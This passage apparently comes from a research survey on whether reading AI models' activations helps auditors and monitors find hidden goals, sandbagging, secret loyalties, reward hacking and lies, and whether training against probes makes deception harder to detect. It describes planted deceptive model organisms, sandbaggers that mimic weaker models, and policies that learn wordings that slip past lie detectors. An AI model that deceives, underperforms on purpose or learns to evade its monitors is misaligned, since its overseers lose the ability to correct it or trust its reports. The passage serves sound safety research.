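A simple control is to run the decoder without activations. Jakkli and colleagues did this with questions about topics that Chinese models censor, including the persecution of Falun Gong. The decoder's answers sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. The decoder was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3, so its weights already contained the facts, and the fine-tuning had apparently weakened its censorship. A decoder's correct answer about information the policy withholds may therefore not depend on the policy's activations at all.

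One of their positive results is harder to explain away. They added a direction for "pirate" to the policy's activations, weakly enough that its output barely changed. A language model that read the output did not detect the change, but the oracle did. So an oracle can detect information that isn't visible in the text, at least when researchers have added it to the activations.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix these problems by changing how the oracle is trained. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split the policy's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle had to answer from the activations of the first part. They also gave the oracle activations from five layers instead of one, used more text written by the policy, and doubled the strength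 of the added activations. Its score on their new benchmark, where chance is 0, rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone raised it to 0.310.

These questions make copying nearby words less useful, but the activations may not contain the answers. The policy's continuation may not yet be determined at the point where Claude split the text, and an oracle that predicts it well still gets credit.

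Bauer and colleagues also argue that some earlier failures were due to how researchers measured performance. Oracles based on Qwen often say "No" whatever the question. On a test for *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle's accuracy was 0.50, but its AUROC, computed from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", was 0.83. This is a good reason to use AUROC, but it doesn't explain Jakkli and colleagues' weak result on sycophancy, because their score of 0.60 was already an AUROC.

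The original oracle also did better with activations from more tokens. When Bauer and colleagues asked it why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with activations from one token and 2.10 with activations from 50. With 50, it outperformed Qwen3-8B reading the full text, although Qwen3-8B had no special training for such questions.

A critic can also sample the oracle repeatedly and accept an answer only when most samples agree. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they required at least eight of ten samples to agree, it answered only 19.4% of the questions but got 94.3% of those right. This filter can remove random guesses, but it would not remove a wrong inference that the oracle makes every time.

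### Detecting that the policy suspects a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the autoencoders to look for *evaluation awareness*, a policy's belief that it is being tested. They read descriptions of the activations at 50 random tokens in each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any description referred to a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses counted as aware, and on seven of those ten, Claude never mentioned in its text that it might be being tested. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

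A decoder that only recovered the input could have produced much of this pattern, because benchmark questions are often recognizable from their text. Some descriptions named the benchmark. The rate tended to fall when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote prompts to be more realistic, but that would also make the tests harder to recognize from the text. Their best evidence is that adding a direction for evaluation awareness to Claude's activations raised the rate and subtracting it lowered the rate, even on tests where Claude never mentioned being tested. This shows that the verbalizer responds to that direction, but not how strongly Claude represents it without the intervention.

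Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether descriptions capture something that the policy uses. A system prompt told Claude that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd one. Claude nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers took the description of one token, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to Claude's activations made it give odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. The system prompt already stated the reward rule, so the description didn't reveal information missing from the text. But the experiment links the meaning of a description to the policy's later choice, and a correct answer to a question can't establish that link by itself.

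### Decoders as part of a monitor

Decoders take far more computation than probes. Describing every token of a 1,000-token transcript at a single layer could require nearly 500,000 tokens of output. A company would probably have to run decoders only on passages that a less compute-intensive method had flagged.

A developer would also have to choose which model to train as the decoder. A copy of the policy can read the activations most easily, but it might inherit the policy's tendency to keep a secret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that oracles trained on top of secret-keeping models very rarely recovered those models' own hidden words. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by copying the model from before it learned the secret, but a developer can do the same only if it has a version of the policy from before the problem arose.

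A decoder can also read the activations of the critic. A language model that monitors an agent may represent signs of cheating that it leaves out of its verdict. In tests with monitors of 7 to 27 billion parameters, autoencoder descriptions of activations at evenly spaced points in the transcript revealed more cheating than the monitors' verdicts, but only on one of three datasets. Descriptions taken where the monitor answered a direct question about cheating did so on two. These results required a classifier trained on the descriptions, because a small language model that read them did little better than chance. Overall, probes worked better than the descriptions, and the monitors' written reasoning recovered more of the cases that the verdicts had missed. Other models had written the transcripts, so the descriptions could reveal only the monitor's interpretation of the transcript, not the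 agent's plans.

Anthropic used its autoencoders in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to check for evaluation awareness that does not appear in a model's output in future audits. They suggest using the descriptions to generate hypotheses, then testing these with other methods, which may take more resources.

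## Whether auditors with internal access find more hidden behavior

Hollinsworth and colleagues could ask each model organism about its hidden goal because they already knew what the goal was. An auditor examining an unfamiliar model has to discover what might be wrong with it before choosing what to ask or which probe to train.

Researchers use *auditing games* to study how well auditors find hidden behavior. One group plants a behavior in a model, and another tries to find it without being told what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in *reward models*, which score answers during training, and to conceal this objective. Three of four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed had only black-box access, but the other three had the training data as well as the weights,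 so their success doesn't show how much reading activations helped.

Anthropic later built a similar model from Llama, and simple black-box methods failed to uncover its objective. A *sparse autoencoder* splits activations into features, much like the transcoder in the poetry experiments. In the autoencoder for this model, a feature related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the biases. But Anthropic did not run an auditing game with this model, so nobody knows whether the feature would have led a team to the objective.

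### Secrets that prompting can draw out

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a secret while denying that they knew it. The secret was a word, an instruction in base64 or the user's gender, and tests of activation oracles and lie detectors have used the same kinds of secret. A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, had to guess the secret from one exchange and the output of one tool.

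One black-box tool was *prefilling*, or writing the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model continue. Another was having the model write the user's next message, since it might have learned to keep secrets only when speaking as the assistant. The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders and the *logit lens*, which converts activations from a middle layer into the words they would produce if the model stopped there.

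When the researchers asked the models directly for their secrets, prefilling and writing as the user each gave the auditor a success rate above 90% on the encoded instructions and the user's gender. White-box tools helped less, and Cywiński and colleagues suggest this is because a model can refuse such a request without retrieving its secret, so the activations contain the secret only some of the time. All the tools did poorly on the secret word, apparently because training had strongly suppressed that English word. Asking for it in another language worked much better.

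White-box tools were more useful on ordinary questions that the models needed their secrets to answer. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues ran the same tools on the original models, which had no secrets. The tools didn't help the auditor there, except on the encoded instructions, which the original model could already partly decode. The tools were therefore detecting something that training had added. But the auditor knew what sort of secret to look for, and when the secret was a gender, it had only two options.

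Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models whose developers had trained them to withhold information. They asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on 12 topics that Chinese models censor, and counted how many of about 1,500 established facts the answers contained. The most effective methods were removing the usual chat format so that the model simply continued a document, showing it 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions, and fine-tuning it on general examples of honesty. Across ten answers to each question, the smaller model revealed 26% of the facts by default and 73% after fine-tuning. (Fine-tuning requires access to the weights but doesn't involve reading activations.)

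The researchers found no evidence that sparse autoencoders helped, because most features just reflected the words in the text. To detect false answers, they asked each model to judge its own answer as if another model had written it. This worked nearly as well as using an uncensored model as the judge. Linear probes matched it on the smaller model and did worse on the larger one, but took less computation.

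This test is more natural than one with a planted secret, but the researchers already knew which topics the models censored. They also favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which probably made prompting look more effective. A method that works on planted secrets may also fail on natural ones. Having the model write as the user was among the best methods in the earlier study, but in this one it made answers less honest than ordinary questioning.

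Some models are also easier to audit because they talk about the planted behavior. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested an auditing agent on 163 models with planted biases. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often the agent found it with black-box methods (correlation 0.79). A black-box success may therefore reflect how the model was made as much as how well the method works.

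### Transcripts with nothing suspicious in them

*Sandbagging* means deliberately underperforming, for example to hide a dangerous ability from evaluators. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had a red team prepare five models, two of them sandbaggers, and a blue team judge which were sandbagging. One sandbagger, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one unless its prompt began with a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The red team also gave two of the three models that were not sandbagging odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion.

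The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It classified only one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

Cedar's transcripts showed no sign of deliberate failure, because Cedar had learned to make a weaker model's mistakes. Its probe scores were high on many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict. After the game, the researchers confirmed that the scores were lower when they supplied the password.

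The blue team had reasons to doubt the probes. They also responded to double negatives, and Oak's probe failed a check in which the blue team told the model to sandbag. Maple, an honest model, scored high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, though this difference disappeared when the researchers later used a larger set. The probes provided good evidence about one sandbagger, but the blue team couldn't easily distinguish it from the probes' errors.

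In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its performance, and the team's estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly. It ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, which would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Fine-tuning was also an imperfect test, because it improved some honest models.

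The game combined methods instead of giving separate teams different access, so it can't show how much the probes helped. Its rules also favored the probes, because the red team could train its models to defeat black-box methods but not white-box detectors.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested models that secretly served a particular party only under a narrow condition. Auditors who didn't know whom the model served never detected the loyalty with any of five black-box techniques, even when they knew the condition. An automated auditing agent also failed, and a manual check found that the loyal behavior had never appeared in its conversations with the models. Reading the activations from those conversations might not have helped, because the loyalty may have been inactive.

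### A tool can find evidence that the auditor doesn't use

AuditBench compares tools on many more models. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as inventing citations, opposing AI regulation or favoring Russia's interests. They taught the behavior through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess by showing them good evasions and, in some cases, also penalizing confessions.

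The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens while chatting with a model and using one extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behavior. With chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. Prefilling, having the model write as the user, and having it continue plain text each gave about the same result. But when another language model generated a varied set of prompts for these methods, the success rate rose to between 51.6% and 58.0%.

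The table shows the average effect of five white-box tools: sparse autoencoders, the logit lens, activation oracles and two kinds of *steering*, which changes activations to influence the model's answers.

| How the model learned the behavior | How it learned not to confess | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Examples of evasion | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Examples of evasion | Less than 1 point |
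| Documents | Penalties for confessing as well | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Penalties for confessing as well | −3.8 points |

The four groups contain equal numbers of models, so the gains and losses nearly cancel. But one tool, steering toward honesty, lowered the average considerably. It cut success to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have. The published averages imply that the other four white-box tools raised success by about 3 points, so internal access sometimes helped, though much less than generating more prompts did.

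White-box tools helped a lot in some audits. In one group of models, an auditor using only chat found the models' opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs, compared with 8 using a sparse autoencoder and 14 using an activation oracle. Two black-box methods with automatically generated prompts each succeeded in 15. No white-box tool helped the auditor find a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When another model prompted the target to write as the user, the target invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the auditor found the habit in up to 15 of 16 runs.

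This comparison may have disadvantaged the white-box tools. The autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the auditor could choose what to ask in its chats. A behavior that appears only for Anthropic researchers might not have been active on any of the 50 prompts.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found a *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool can return useful evidence without improving the auditor's conclusions. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the auditor responded with generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. The auditor sometimes wasted black-box evidence too. Conversation summaries described one model becoming steadily more enthusiastic, and the auditor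 mistook this for sycophancy.

White-box evidence can also make a weak report look well supported. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (2026), reports written with white-box evidence cited about 10 pieces of evidence each, compared with about 4 for reports written with black-box evidence. Shuffling which white-box evidence was marked as relevant lowered the number only slightly. Five reviewers found that white-box evidence made the reports' claims less well grounded in 53 of 60 cases and the reports less useful in 41. Giving the auditor both kinds of evidence looked more promising, but those packages contained seven times as many items as the black-box ones.

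### Behavior that nobody planted

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow behavior can leave unusually clear traces in its activations. Cywiński and colleagues found this in an earlier version of their experiment, where white-box tools were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They fixed the problem by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

*Would this change your answer?* tests whether white-box tools explain behavior that researchers didn't plant. An investigating agent looked through models' answers to real users for surprising behavior, then edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names had apparently caused it.

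The researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether edits like this would change a model's behavior. It saw the transcript and could consult an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three improved its predictions for either of the two main models tested. This result is strong evidence about current tools because the four researchers had helped develop two of the three. They also tried other predicting models and had Claude Fable 5 work overnight on better ways to use the tools, without success.

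The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behavior in question, but almost never connected the two. The natural language autoencoder's output explicitly described the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behavior. The predictor therefore had to guess whether a concept that appeared near a behavior was causing it.

This experiment tested explaining behavior that the investigating agent had already found, not discovering it. Predicting the effect of an edit is also an unusual task, because an auditor with access to the model could make the edit and see. And the tools might be more useful for behavior that leaves no visible trace, which the investigating agent could not have selected.

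*Reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task, also arises without anyone planting it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Bergen and colleagues as evidence that models represent reward hacking clearly enough for a probe to detect. This supports detection but not discovery, which would require finding a kind of hack that nobody had yet described.

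A general warning sign in a model's activations might help auditors find cheating. The paper *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) used everyday stories, with no examples of hacking, to find a direction in activations for a task going badly. On impossible or difficult coding tasks, this signal rose over the turns before a model cheated. Subtracting a moderate amount of it also made one model, Qwen3.6-27B, cheat less. But in GPT-OSS-20B the signal was as high in honest failures as in hacking runs, so an auditor could use it to decide where to look but not to determine whether the model had cheated.

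A model's output is sometimes enough to reveal its hacks. The forum post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes training a small model on arithmetic with a bug in the program that checked its answers. Probes detected the resulting hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the text. The model had learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment doesn't show whether probes would help with subtle ones.

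### Conditions for a fair comparison

Auditors should start with the same information about the model. If only one team has the training data or knows what kind of secret to look for, the comparison can't isolate the value of activations. Studies should also test reading activations, changing them and fine-tuning separately, because an auditor with access to the weights may succeed with one and fail with the others. They should define "black-box" precisely too, since some commercial services let users chat with a model but not write the start of its answer or remove the chat format.

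Prompting effort should also be equal. If a behavior appears in 1% of conversations, an auditor has an 18% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 independent conversations and a 95% chance in 300. In AuditBench, the most successful black-box tools used a second model to write prompts, and the tools' output didn't count toward the auditor's token limit. A fair test would give every auditor the same total computation and let the white-box tools read activations from the same varied prompts. *How to train your model organism* partly does this by deducting two of its auditor's 15 turns for each use of a white-box tool. The effort of building a tool should count too, perhaps divided among all the audits that will use it.

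Access to the policy's written reasoning can change the result. Casademunt and colleagues turned reasoning off when testing ways to draw out the facts. In the two lie-detection studies, Cooney and colleagues gave their text judge the reasoning, while Hollinsworth and colleagues did not give it to their text monitors. Researchers could test whether activations reveal anything that the reasoning doesn't by comparing four conditions: the visible conversation alone, the conversation with reasoning, and each of these with activations added.

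The planted behavior should be equally hard to find for auditors with and without internal access. Training a model to resist confession makes the behavior harder to find by prompting, but may not change what a white-box tool can read. The sandbagging game's rules banned training against white-box detectors, which created a similar imbalance.

White-box tools also need a control, like Cywiński and colleagues' test on the original models.

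Finally, some of the models should have no hidden behavior. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behavior, and the auditor could make ten guesses without a penalty for wrong ones, so an auditor that suspected every model of something could do well. In the sandbagging game, the same approach would have falsely accused three out of five models.

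## Whether training could make the policy's representations unreadable

Auditors examine a model after training, but if a critic proves useful, developers will be tempted to use it during training too. Suppose a probe gives a high score whenever the server agent is preparing to switch off the log, and the company penalizes the agent for high scores. The agent might then give up the plan, or it might keep making it in a form that the probe misses.

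The policy's activations could also become unreadable even if training doesn't penalize it for what the critic finds in them. Every training update changes the weights, so a probe fitted to the activations at one point may no longer fit them later. A policy that knows people read its activations might also alter them deliberately. Keeping the critic out of training removes the reward for fooling it, but it doesn't prevent accidental drift, and it may not stop a policy that can guess what critics look for.

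### Two ways to lower a penalty

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He summarizes this as "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

Leaving false alarms aside, the chance that an answer sets off a detector is

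P(alarm) = P(deceptive) × P(detected, given that it is deceptive).

If 10% of a policy's answers are deceptive and the detector catches 90% of those, it flags 9% of all answers. Training could cut this to 1% by reducing deceptive answers to 1.1% of the total, or by leaving them at 10% and reducing the share the detector catches to 10%. Both changes earn the same reward, and a developer who watches only the rate of flagged answers can't tell which one happened.

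This shows that either outcome is possible under the penalty, but not which one training will reach. Neel Nanda's forum post *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* argues that gradient descent tends to take the easiest path. The detector therefore has to be very robust if the policy can do well only by defeating it. But if honest behavior earns almost as much reward, defeating the detector only has to be harder than learning to be honest.

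### Pushing on activations and choosing among outputs

How easy it is to defeat a detector depends on how training uses its score. The most direct way is to add the score to the loss and let gradients flow through the probe. For a linear probe with p = σ(w·h + b), the gradient of p with respect to the activations h is

p(1 − p)w,

so each update pushes the activations away from the direction w that the probe reads. The example probe from earlier had w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, and gave a lie with activations (1.5, 0.5) a score of 0.88. The gradient there is about (0.21, −0.105). Moving the activations five times that far in the opposite direction takes them to (0.45, 1.025), where the score is 0.35. The lie could still have exactly the same words. (Real training changes weights, which then change the activations, but it follows the same gradient.)

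In ordinary reinforcement learning, the score only lowers a reward. The policy writes an output y, which earns a task reward R and a detector score d, and the update is proportional to

(R − λd) · ∇log π(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the policy gives to y and λ sets the size of the penalty. The second factor is the change in the weights that makes y more likely. The number in front of it determines only whether to make that change or its opposite, and how large to make it.

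Suppose someone asks the server agent whether the log ran all night, and it tries three answers. With λ = 1, the answers earn these rewards.

| Answer | R | d | R − λd | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admits that the log was off | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.03 |
| States that the log ran all night | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.27 |
| Changes the subject to the night's backups | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.23 |

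Many algorithms reinforce answers in proportion to the last column, so this agent would learn mainly to change the subject, although the penalty did discourage the plain lie. To make the honest answer the best one, λ would have to be above (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.3 − 0.1) = 2. But if the evasive answer also scored 0.1, no value of λ would make the honest answer best.

If the detector reads the current policy's activations, the true gradient of the expected reward has another term:

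E[(R − λd) · ∇log π(y)] − λ · E[∇d(y)].

The second term pushes directly on the activations, but standard policy-gradient methods leave it out because they treat d as a constant. At any moment in training, the same context and output also produce the same activations and therefore the same score, so the reward can favor one output over another but not one way of computing the same output over another.

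That offers some protection, but it doesn't stop the policy from learning outputs that mislead people and happen to score low. If the policy reasons in writing, the reasoning is part of the output, and training can favor reasoning that leads to lower scores later on. Each update also changes weights that the policy uses for everything, so representations may shift as a side effect. A developer can also bring back the direct pressure by selecting among trained policies, for instance by training ten versions and releasing the one with the lowest scores.

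Researchers disagree about which form of training is worse. Nanda worries more about gradients that flow through the probe than about reinforcement learning. A commenter on the post expected those gradients to mostly defeat the one probe they flow through, and expected reinforcement learning to teach the policy a way of thinking that avoids many probes. Another comment points out that reward models, which developers have long used, are already much like a probe on a network's last layer. But a reward model usually reads its own activations, not the policy's, so experience with reward models doesn't show what happens when a probe reads the policy.

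### A small test of both forms

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) tried two ways of training Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, against probes. The probes detected toxic replies to hostile internet comments.

In one experiment, the model learned to imitate toxic comments while a probe's score was part of the loss, so gradients flowed through the probe. In the other, a probe only chose training examples. The original model wrote five replies to each comment, and the probe picked the least toxic and the most toxic. The researchers then trained the model to prefer the least toxic reply with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from fixed pairs of texts. For comparison, they also had a text classifier choose the pairs.

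Afterward, they measured the AUROC of the probes they had trained against, of similar probes they had held out, and of new probes trained on the finished model.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | New probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, gradients through one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Imitation, gradients through ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
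| DPO, text classifier chooses pairs | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses pairs | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose pairs | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Training with gradients through a single probe lowered that probe's AUROC slightly, from 0.974 to 0.942. The AUROC of held-out probes fell less, and that of new probes did not fall. This fits the commenter's guess that direct gradients mostly defeat one probe. Wehner and Fritz believe that training lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies together, leaving their order mostly intact. If so, a critic that kept its old threshold could miss many toxic replies even though its AUROC had hardly changed.

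The researchers suggest that DPO with a probe preserves the features the probe reads because the model needs them to tell preferred from rejected replies. But DPO receives only the texts, whether a probe or a classifier chose them, so any difference between the two methods must come from which texts were chosen or from chance. Chance is a serious possibility, since each condition had one run and the results were noisy. Toxicity is also easy to see in text, which makes it a poor stand-in for a concealed plan.

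### A lie detector that chooses which answers get checked

Cundy and Gleave (2025) ran a larger experiment on deception in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*. They imagine a developer who has cheap reviewers, who prefer a convincing lie to the truth, and expensive reviewers, who prefer the truth. A probe scores every answer, and the suspicious ones go to the expensive reviewers. Cundy and Gleave call this Scalable Oversight via Lie Detectors (SOLiD).

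Their dataset, DolusChat, has about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one of them, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children because of a faulty filter, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. A linear probe learned from 5% of the examples, using activations from the original model's middle layer. For the rest, simulated reviewers valued an undetected lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a detected lie at −1. They preferred an answer worth a to one worth b with probability

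eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

so an undetected lie beat the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie about 12% of the time.

Cundy and Gleave then trained Llama-3.1-8B on these preferences with either DPO or *GRPO*, a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

With GRPO, how often the policy lied depended heavily on the probe's recall, the share of lies it caught. A policy trained with a probe at 95% recall lied in 8% of its answers, and one trained with a probe at 57% recall lied in 93%. Deception rose abruptly, exceeding 85% once recall fell below about 75%. With DPO, deception rose gradually as recall fell. It was 15% at 82% recall and stayed under 25% at realistic recall levels.

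The labeling rewards show that the GRPO policies had learned which lies would pass. If the probe catches a share r of lies, a policy that lies without regard to the probe earns on average

2(1 − r) − r = 2 − 3r.

Telling the truth gets a reward of 1, so this kind of lying gets a higher reward only when the recall r is below one third. At 57% recall, its reward would be 0.29. The policy still lied in 93% of its answers, and nearly all of them scored below the threshold used in training. Learning which wordings avoid detection is much harder with DPO, which gives the policy one fixed pair per prompt, than with GRPO, which lets it try many wordings.

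The result also depended on how far training could move the policy. GRPO includes a penalty on *KL divergence*, which measures how much the policy's output probabilities differ from those of a reference model. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty led to undetected lies in roughly 90% of answers, and strengthening it brought deception down toward zero. With a probe that caught about 90% of lies, the penalty mattered much less. The penalty encouraged honesty because the reference model was already fairly honest, so holding a policy close to a dishonest model would presumably preserve the dishonesty.

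The probe always read the *original* model's activations, on the dataset's ready-made answers during labeling and on the trained policy's answers during evaluation. A change in the policy's own representations could affect the probe's score only by changing the text. The policies therefore evaded the probe through their wording, and the experiment is no evidence that they hid anything in their activations. Many deceptive answers still scored well above truthful ones, so a lower threshold could have caught them, with more false alarms.

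### Larger policies

A more capable policy might be better at finding lies that the detector misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* repeated the GRPO-style experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. A controller adjusted the KL penalty during training to keep each policy's KL divergence near 0.15, so that training could change models of every size by about the same amount.

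With the probe set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. The trend was clear for both model families when the probe was set to catch at least 90% of lies, but weaker or absent at lower settings. A version that rejected every flagged answer without consulting an expensive reviewer did about as well.

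This result is encouraging, though it may be due as much to the models' starting points as to the oversight. Before this training, the smallest models deceived users in about 80% of answers and the largest in under 20%. Across 14 groups of runs, the researchers compared the effect of the reference model's deception rate with that of the reward model's preference for undetected lies, and found no significant difference in 12. However, larger reward models learned the cheap reviewers' preference for undetected lies better at lower recall, which pushed larger models toward more deception.

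The high recall also applies only to lies like those in the dataset, most of which a model wrote when instructed to deceive. At its working threshold, the probe flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies told by the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 2% of those told by the 70-billion-parameter one. Many of these lies were subtle, and several disclosed the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer did.

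Training also tended to produce subtle deception. A policy trained with 70% recall might assure a museum's curator that preparations for a gala were going well and leave out that a prized vase was probably a counterfeit. A judge that classified each of that policy's answers as truthful or deceptive counted 57.5% as deceptive. A stricter judge, which gave more weight to omissions, counted 74%, and a person who reviewed the 33 disputed answers agreed with the stricter judge on 28. By the stricter count, 30% of the original model's answers were deceptive. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers raised this to 47%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 74%. A developer therefore has to check whether the tool used to measure deception misses the same kinds of deception as the one used in training.

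A probe set for high recall can wrongly flag many honest answers on data unlike its training data. According to FAR.AI's summary of the study, a probe trained on DolusChat and set to catch 90% of lies wrongly flagged 0.3% of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's honest answers and 1.9% of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's. Probes trained on other datasets flagged 3.7% to 14% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. A developer could reduce these false positives by raising the threshold, but that lowers recall, and GRPO learned to deceive when recall was low.

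### Putting the probe's score in the reward

SOLiD uses the probe only to label data, and the policy never receives the probe's score. Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) instead made white-box deception probes part of reinforcement learning. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that obfuscation appeared, but that a strong enough limit on KL divergence or a suitably weighted penalty prevented it.

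Both conditions make sense given the update rule. In the server agent example, the evasive answer stopped being the best one when λ rose above 2. A KL limit penalizes moving far from a reference model that seldom gives such answers. However, KL divergence compares output probabilities, so the limit restrains the policy's representations only to the extent that changing them also changes the output. Two policies with a divergence of zero could still have quite different activations.

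*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* describes FAR.AI's work on reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards as showing surprisingly little optimization against probes. This is compatible with the obfuscation that Taufeeque and colleagues saw if the policies mainly changed their outputs, as the update rule implies they would. Other researchers have trained models to evade critics that read activations. Wehner and Fritz summarize that work as finding that simple linear probes are more vulnerable than some other designs.

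### Representations that the policy needs

FAR.AI's team also argues that a policy depends on its internal representations to do its tasks. Learning entirely new ones late in training is difficult, and suppressing old ones tends to make the policy less capable. The server agent, for example, can't manage the server without representing whether the log is running. If training scrambled that representation, the agent would become worse at its job and lose reward.

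The argument is stronger for the information than for any particular way of reading it. Wehner and Fritz trained ten toxicity probes on different samples from the same dataset. The average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was only 0.25, so moving activations one unit against one probe's direction moves them on average only a quarter of a unit against another's. A policy can therefore lower one probe's score while keeping the information that the probe detected. This did not measurably harm the models in their experiment, since those trained with gradients through a probe predicted Wikipedia text as well as the model trained without one.

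The load-bearing argument therefore gives better grounds for expecting that some probe will work after training than for expecting that the old one will. It also applies only if the policy uses the information. The agent needs to know whether the log is on, but it may not need a general representation of deceiving someone, which many lie detectors try to find. The argument also concerns the later stages of training. If developers penalized a probe's score from the start of pretraining, the policy could form its representations under that pressure and wouldn't have to give up an existing one.

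### Drift without a critic

Some of the largest drops in probe AUROC in Wehner and Fritz's results came from training that involved no probe. After DPO with a text classifier, held-out probes had an AUROC of 0.866 and new ones only 0.770. If this training had only moved the relevant direction, new probes should have done at least as well as the held-out ones. Toxicity may have become harder for any linear probe to read, or the new probes may have had too few examples to learn from, because this model gave toxic replies to only 11 of 100 test prompts.

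Fine-tuning can also weaken a lie detector that wasn't used in the training, as apparently happened to Cooney and colleagues' Did-You-Lie probe. The scaling study didn't find this problem. For the Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, it trained new probes on the finished policies' activations and measured undetected deception again. At every level of recall, results from the old and new probes differed by no more than the variation between runs. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't seem to make a probe go out of date quickly, at least when policies stay close to their reference model. The new probes also didn't catch noticeably more lies. They learned from the same kinds of example as the old ones, and these policies' lies escaped detection through their wording.

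### Retraining the critic

A critic might keep detecting the policy's lies if it learned from new ones. The best recent evidence comes from critics that read text. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent and its monitor together. The monitor reads everything the agent did and has to identify a deceptive act, quote the evidence and explain how the evidence supports the accusation. A third, fixed model checks the accusation. A confirmed accusation earns the monitor a reward and the agent a penalty, while an unsupported one earns the monitor a penalty.

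The agents had first learned to cheat through training that rewarded only success. In one task, a user questions the agent, which plays a professional who has made a mistake or is pursuing a hidden aim. In another, the agent answers questions with a search tool but can also use a forbidden tool that supplies the correct answers. The table compares the full method with a version in which the monitor stops learning.

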